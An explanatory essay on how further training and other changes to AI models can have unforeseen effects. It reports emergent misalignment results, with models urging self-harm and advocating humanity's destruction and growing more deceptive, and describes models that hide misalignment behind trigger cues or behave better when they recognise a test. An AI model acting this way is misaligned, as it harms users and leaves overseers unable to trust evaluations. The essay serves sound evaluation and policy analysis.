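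This approach doesn't work for everything. People stray from the intended use, as when a patient describing a headache to a symptom program mentions wanting to die. Some claims also aren't about any particular use. A developer that promises its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon is making a claim about everything anyone might type, including requests disguised as schoolwork.

### Narrow training with broad effects

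In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

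Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither showed the effect. A change plan that permitted training on "programming examples, including some with security flaws" would therefore have covered both the harmful dataset and a harmless one, which differed in whether the user had asked for flawed code.

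A model trained on examples of bad advice about money can fit them, roughly speaking, by learning to give bad advice about money or by learning to give bad advice in general. Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* suggests that training favours the broader solution because it is more stable and fits the examples better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to steer a model away from that solution, but found no strong cases of a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

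Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight models with published weights. They trained each on 13 datasets known to cause it, such as incorrect financial advice, and then asked up to 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out questions on the subject of the training. If a behaviour appears in a share $r$ of answers before training and $r'$ after it, they define the shift as

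$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Capability (points) | Refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
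| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemma-4-31B is the most worrying case for a plan like Alder's. Its capability scores and refusals hardly changed, it became only slightly more sycophantic, and it gave no more help with weapons. It might well have passed all five of Alder's tests. But its deception score rose by 0.425, which for a model that started at 50% would mean an increase to about 71%. (The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before training, so the test is a harsh one.)

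The effect depended on both the training answers and the model. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely changed. The effect also varied enormously between models, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method left part of its unusual architecture untouched. Language models graded the answers, and the researchers trained each combination only once, so the exact figures could change. Some of Ministral's bad answers may also reflect lost ability.

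Still, keeping harmful examples out of the training data isn't enough to avoid the problem. Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which other researchers caused emergent misalignment with examples that looked innocent individually, such as statements of aesthetic preference. Others caused it by letting a model learn to cheat on harmless tasks, sometimes in the kind of training that developers use for real products.

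Limiting the size of the change doesn't help much either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with the smallest possible kind of adapter. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it contains 10,000 numbers, while the matrix contains 25 million. They trained it on about 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. If these averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take three million tokens. Alder's plan allows further training with 0.1% of the original compute. For a model first trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be enough for 15 billion tokens, or 5,000 such passes.

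Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. They first found that 40 examples of good advice largely reversed the misalignment, and that more bad advice then failed to bring it back. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

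This makes the effect seem less fundamental to language models, but it also makes an adequate change plan harder to write. Hardly any developer would think to specify the length of its training answers, and a reviewer would have no reason to ask about it.

Nobody can yet reliably predict the side effects of training from a description of it, but better forecasts may be possible. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that works for ordinary updates, a developer could use it in the impact assessment to choose which behaviours to test.

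### More ability from the same weights

A model can also become more capable without being retrained if a single setting, its reasoning effort, is raised. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in tests on mathematics, science and coding, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort.

Users can get a similar gain by asking repeatedly. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the user can tell when it has succeeded, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

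$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%.$$

With 100 attempts, the chance of success is above 99.9%. Repeated attempts work best where results are easy to check, such as whether a program breaks into a test computer. Tools can similarly help by letting the model run its code and correct the errors.

A hospital can't do this with a mammography classifier, which performs the same calculation on each image however long anyone waits. Alder's plan forbids its developer from adding tools or shortening the default reasoning time, but customers can connect their own tools, and an attacker can make 100 attempts without telling anybody. Extra effort will mostly raise Alder's score, so aClaim that it answers at least 88.5% of medical questions correctly is fairly reliable. But whether Alder can do something dangerous depends on how hard somebody tries, so a claim that it can't is much less reliable.

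### What a passed test leaves out

Training the mammography company's classifier to do well on fresh images from screening clinics is harmless, because those images sample its whole intended use. Alder's tests sample only five small parts of what people use it for. A developer that knows this will naturally collect training examples about the tested topics, such as false beliefs and dangerous requests. New test questions prevent the model from memorising answers, but they come from the same five categories, so the model can improve in those and get worse at everything else.

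Emergent misalignment research gives some idea of how much a narrow test can miss. Most studies ask the same eight open-ended questions as the original experiment and report the percentage of harmful answers. Domingues and colleagues compared this percentage with their eight separate measures. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the usual questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Models trained on incorrect financial advice scored 18% and models trained to be sycophantic scored 17%, but the overall shift in the sycophantic models was more than twice as large.

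The eight questions measure the overall size of the problem reasonably well but are much worse at showing which behaviour has changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.

Attempts to fix a model that failed a test can make the test less informative. Domingues and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which some remedies for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The treated models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. If a developer retrained Alder after a failed test, the new version might behave the same way without the developer knowing.

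Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them. Suppose Alder 1.0 endorses users' false beliefs in 7.5% of real conversations, but recognises 20% of test conversations as tests and never endorses false beliefs in those. Its measured rate is then 7.5% × 0.8 = 6%. The next version endorses false beliefs in 12% of real conversations but recognises 60% of the tests, so its measured rate is 12% × 0.4 = 4.8%. The evaluator would record an improvement, although the real rate had risen by more than half. Comparing two versions on the same questions normally cancels out the test's faults, but not if the new version recognises tests more often.

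These figures are invented, but OpenAI's chief scientist expects the problem to grow. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) forecast on 22 November that models would become still more aware of evaluation and training, and that the main methods of auditing alignment would decline further. The passage is quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

An evaluator could make tests harder to recognise by replaying real users' requests, with their permission. This would help most with common requests, because dangerous requests are rare and somebody usually has to write them for the test.

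### Limiting the outcome instead

If nobody can foresee what a change will do, regulators could limit the result instead of the change. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), proposes something similar, though for successive generations of powerful models rather than small updates. The proposal would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could be relaxed as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't name anyone to enforce it.

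OpenAI's preferred yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$. Over $N$ tokens, the *loss* is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and perplexity is $e^{H}$. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a level that the loss may not fall below.

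Pachocki supports this measure by arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that surprising new abilities have mainly come from getting better at it. A limit on loss would apply whatever methods a developer used, including ones nobody has invented yet. A limit on compute can't account for better methods, which keep getting more out of the same compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and added Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

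First, it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, especially from *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
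|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit can also miss gains made over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

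Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* independently estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss, using 19 reasoning models with published weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. So about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and notes that halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

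Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a developer could, with almost no effort, alter its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

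Honest measurements can also differ, because companies' systems divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 60, the loss per token is 0.75 when one company's system divides it into 80 tokens and 0.60 when another's divides it into 100, even though the predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead corrects for this. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, except by deliberate sabotage.

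The third objection matters most for change plans. If a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. The limit would therefore push developers towards changes whose side effects are hardest to foresee.

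Pretraining loss would be useless for Alder's updates in any case. Developers measure it before they adjust a model's personality, so the figure for GPT-4o was the same before and after the update that made it flatter users. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures would catch more, but a model can still change in ways that none of them covers.

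Other outcome limits don't depend on tests of the model. UpDoc's insulin app, for example, limits each dose change whatever its language model writes. A bank could let a model prepare payments but require a person to approve any above $1,000. Such limits hold even if the supplier replaces the model. But they work only for outcomes that ordinary software can recognise and block, so they couldn't reliably prevent bad advice about a marriage, for example.

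### Changes and claims for which the assumption holds

The assumption that limits on a change also limit its effects is safest for changes meant to leave the answers unchanged, such as moving a model to new chips or storing its weights with fewer digits. The old version serves as the reference standard. Any difference in the answers is a side effect, and the developer can measure it on any prompt without knowing the right answer.

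There is even a mathematical guarantee. For one prompt, let $P$ and $Q$ be the old and new versions' probability distributions over complete answers. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D(P\|Q)$ measures how far apart they are, and a developer that has both sets of weights can estimate it. For any set of answers $A$, such as those that contain a dangerous dose,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P\|Q)}.$$

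If the divergence is 0.0002, the probability of any kind of answer has changed by at most one percentage point, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. A list of permitted changes can't guarantee a limit on those untested effects.

The divergence adds up over the length of an answer. At 0.001 per token, the limit is 2.2 percentage points for a one-token answer but 50 for a 500-token answer, which is useless. The guarantee also applies only to prompts that the developer has measured, and even a one-point limit is far too wide for rare failures. The guarantee is therefore most useful for a model that makes short decisions on a known type of input, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency.

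Edits to a system prompt are harder to judge. People can read them and reverse them quickly, but the word limits added to Claude Code's system prompt did harm that weeks of testing had missed. Giving a model new tools has large effects, though evaluators can often foresee what kind, such as the model following hidden instructions on web pages.

The assumption is weakest for further training. The benign controls suggest that most narrow training does little damage elsewhere, so developers needn't treat every update as an emergency. But evaluators can't tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones by the amount of training or a plain description of the data. After any further training, an evaluator can still support a claim about average performance on a defined task by sampling that task and testing again. A few declared tests aren't enough, however, to carry over a claim that the model is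 honest or has no dangerous ability. For those claims, even a small amount of further training should require a new, broad evaluation that includes behaviours the developer didn't intend to change.
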